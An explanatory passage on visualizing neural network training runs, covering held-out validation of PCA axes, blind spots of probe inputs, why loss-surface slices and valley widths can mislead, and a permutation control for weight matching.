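To test whether the axes describe more than the runs that produced them, we can fit the axes to some of the runs and project the others onto them. If the held-out runs vary about as much along these axes as the fitted runs do, the axes capture something the runs have in common. An unrelated random walk would fail this test. In 10,000 dimensions, a random walk's own first two components account for 76% of its variance, but the first two components of a different walk account for only about 0.02% of it.

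*Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* uses a similar procedure for brain recordings. It fits components to part of the data, projects the rest onto them, and compares the resulting variance with that from 10,000 shuffles of the cells' identities. For training runs, we should leave out whole runs instead of individual checkpoints. Neighboring checkpoints in a run are almost identical, so a left-out checkpoint would fit the axes even if the run were a random walk.

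The axes should stay fixed during this test, because refitting PCA to a slightly different set of runs can flip an axis or rotate two axes of similar variance into each other. Either would look like a change in the runs. *Validation in Principal Components Analysis Applied to EEG Data* avoids this by projecting its resampled data onto the original components.

### Differences the probe inputs can't show

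A plot of outputs shows only the differences that appear on the chosen inputs. For example, PCA on the outputs for the four XOR training points would put both families of XOR networks in the same place. Adding $(0,0)$ as a fifth input would separate them, because their outputs differ there.

Common inputs can also outweigh rare ones. Suppose two networks differ by 0.2 on each of 990 common probe inputs and by 1 on each of 10 rare ones. The common inputs contribute about 40 to the squared distance and the rare ones only 10, although the networks disagree five times as much on each rare input.

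Carroll and colleagues point out that their method also works with inputs from outside the training distribution. We can therefore repeat the plot with a different kind of probe, such as rare words for a language model or altered images for a classifier. Adding more probes of the same kind would not help. If two runs overlap in the first plot but separate in the second, they have learned different functions that agree on ordinary inputs.

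### A loss surface is a slice

Some plots draw the training path on top of a loss surface. To make the surface, researchers choose a center $\theta^*$ and two directions $\delta$ and $\eta$, and compute

$$L(\theta^*+\alpha\delta+\beta\eta)$$

over a grid of values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Every point on the surface is the loss of a network that lies exactly in the plane. The checkpoints usually lie outside it, so the height under a checkpoint's projection is the loss of a different network.

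A PCA picture can make a path seem to pass through a region of high loss that it actually goes around. For example, a curved path of zero loss connects two solutions of the two-unit linear network. If we project this path onto the straight line between its ends, its middle lands on the point where all the weights are zero and the loss is 1. Labeling or coloring each checkpoint by its true loss reveals the mismatch.

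The apparent steepness of a surface can also mislead. Li and colleagues trained a nine-layer image classifier with batches of 128 and 8,192 images and plotted the loss along the line through the two solutions. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution lay in a wide valley and the large-batch one in a narrow valley. Weight decay reversed the widths, but the small-batch network did better on new images both times.

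The widths of the valleys mostly reflected the size of the weights. With batch normalization, that size does not affect the function the network computes, but a step of fixed length changes a network with small weights more. Li and colleagues therefore rescale each random direction so that each of its filters (the incoming weights of one channel or unit) has the same length as the corresponding filter in the network. After this correction, the widths differed much less, and networks in wider valleys had lower test error.

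### Matched and unmatched weights

Plotting the weights before and after weight matching shows how much of the gap between seeds matching can remove. A good control is a copy of one run with its hidden units reordered in the same random way at every checkpoint, plotted as if it were another run. The copy always computes the same function as the original, so any gap between them comes entirely from how the units are numbered. If two real runs are no farther apart than the original and its copy, the unmatched plot gives no evidence that the two runs learned different things.
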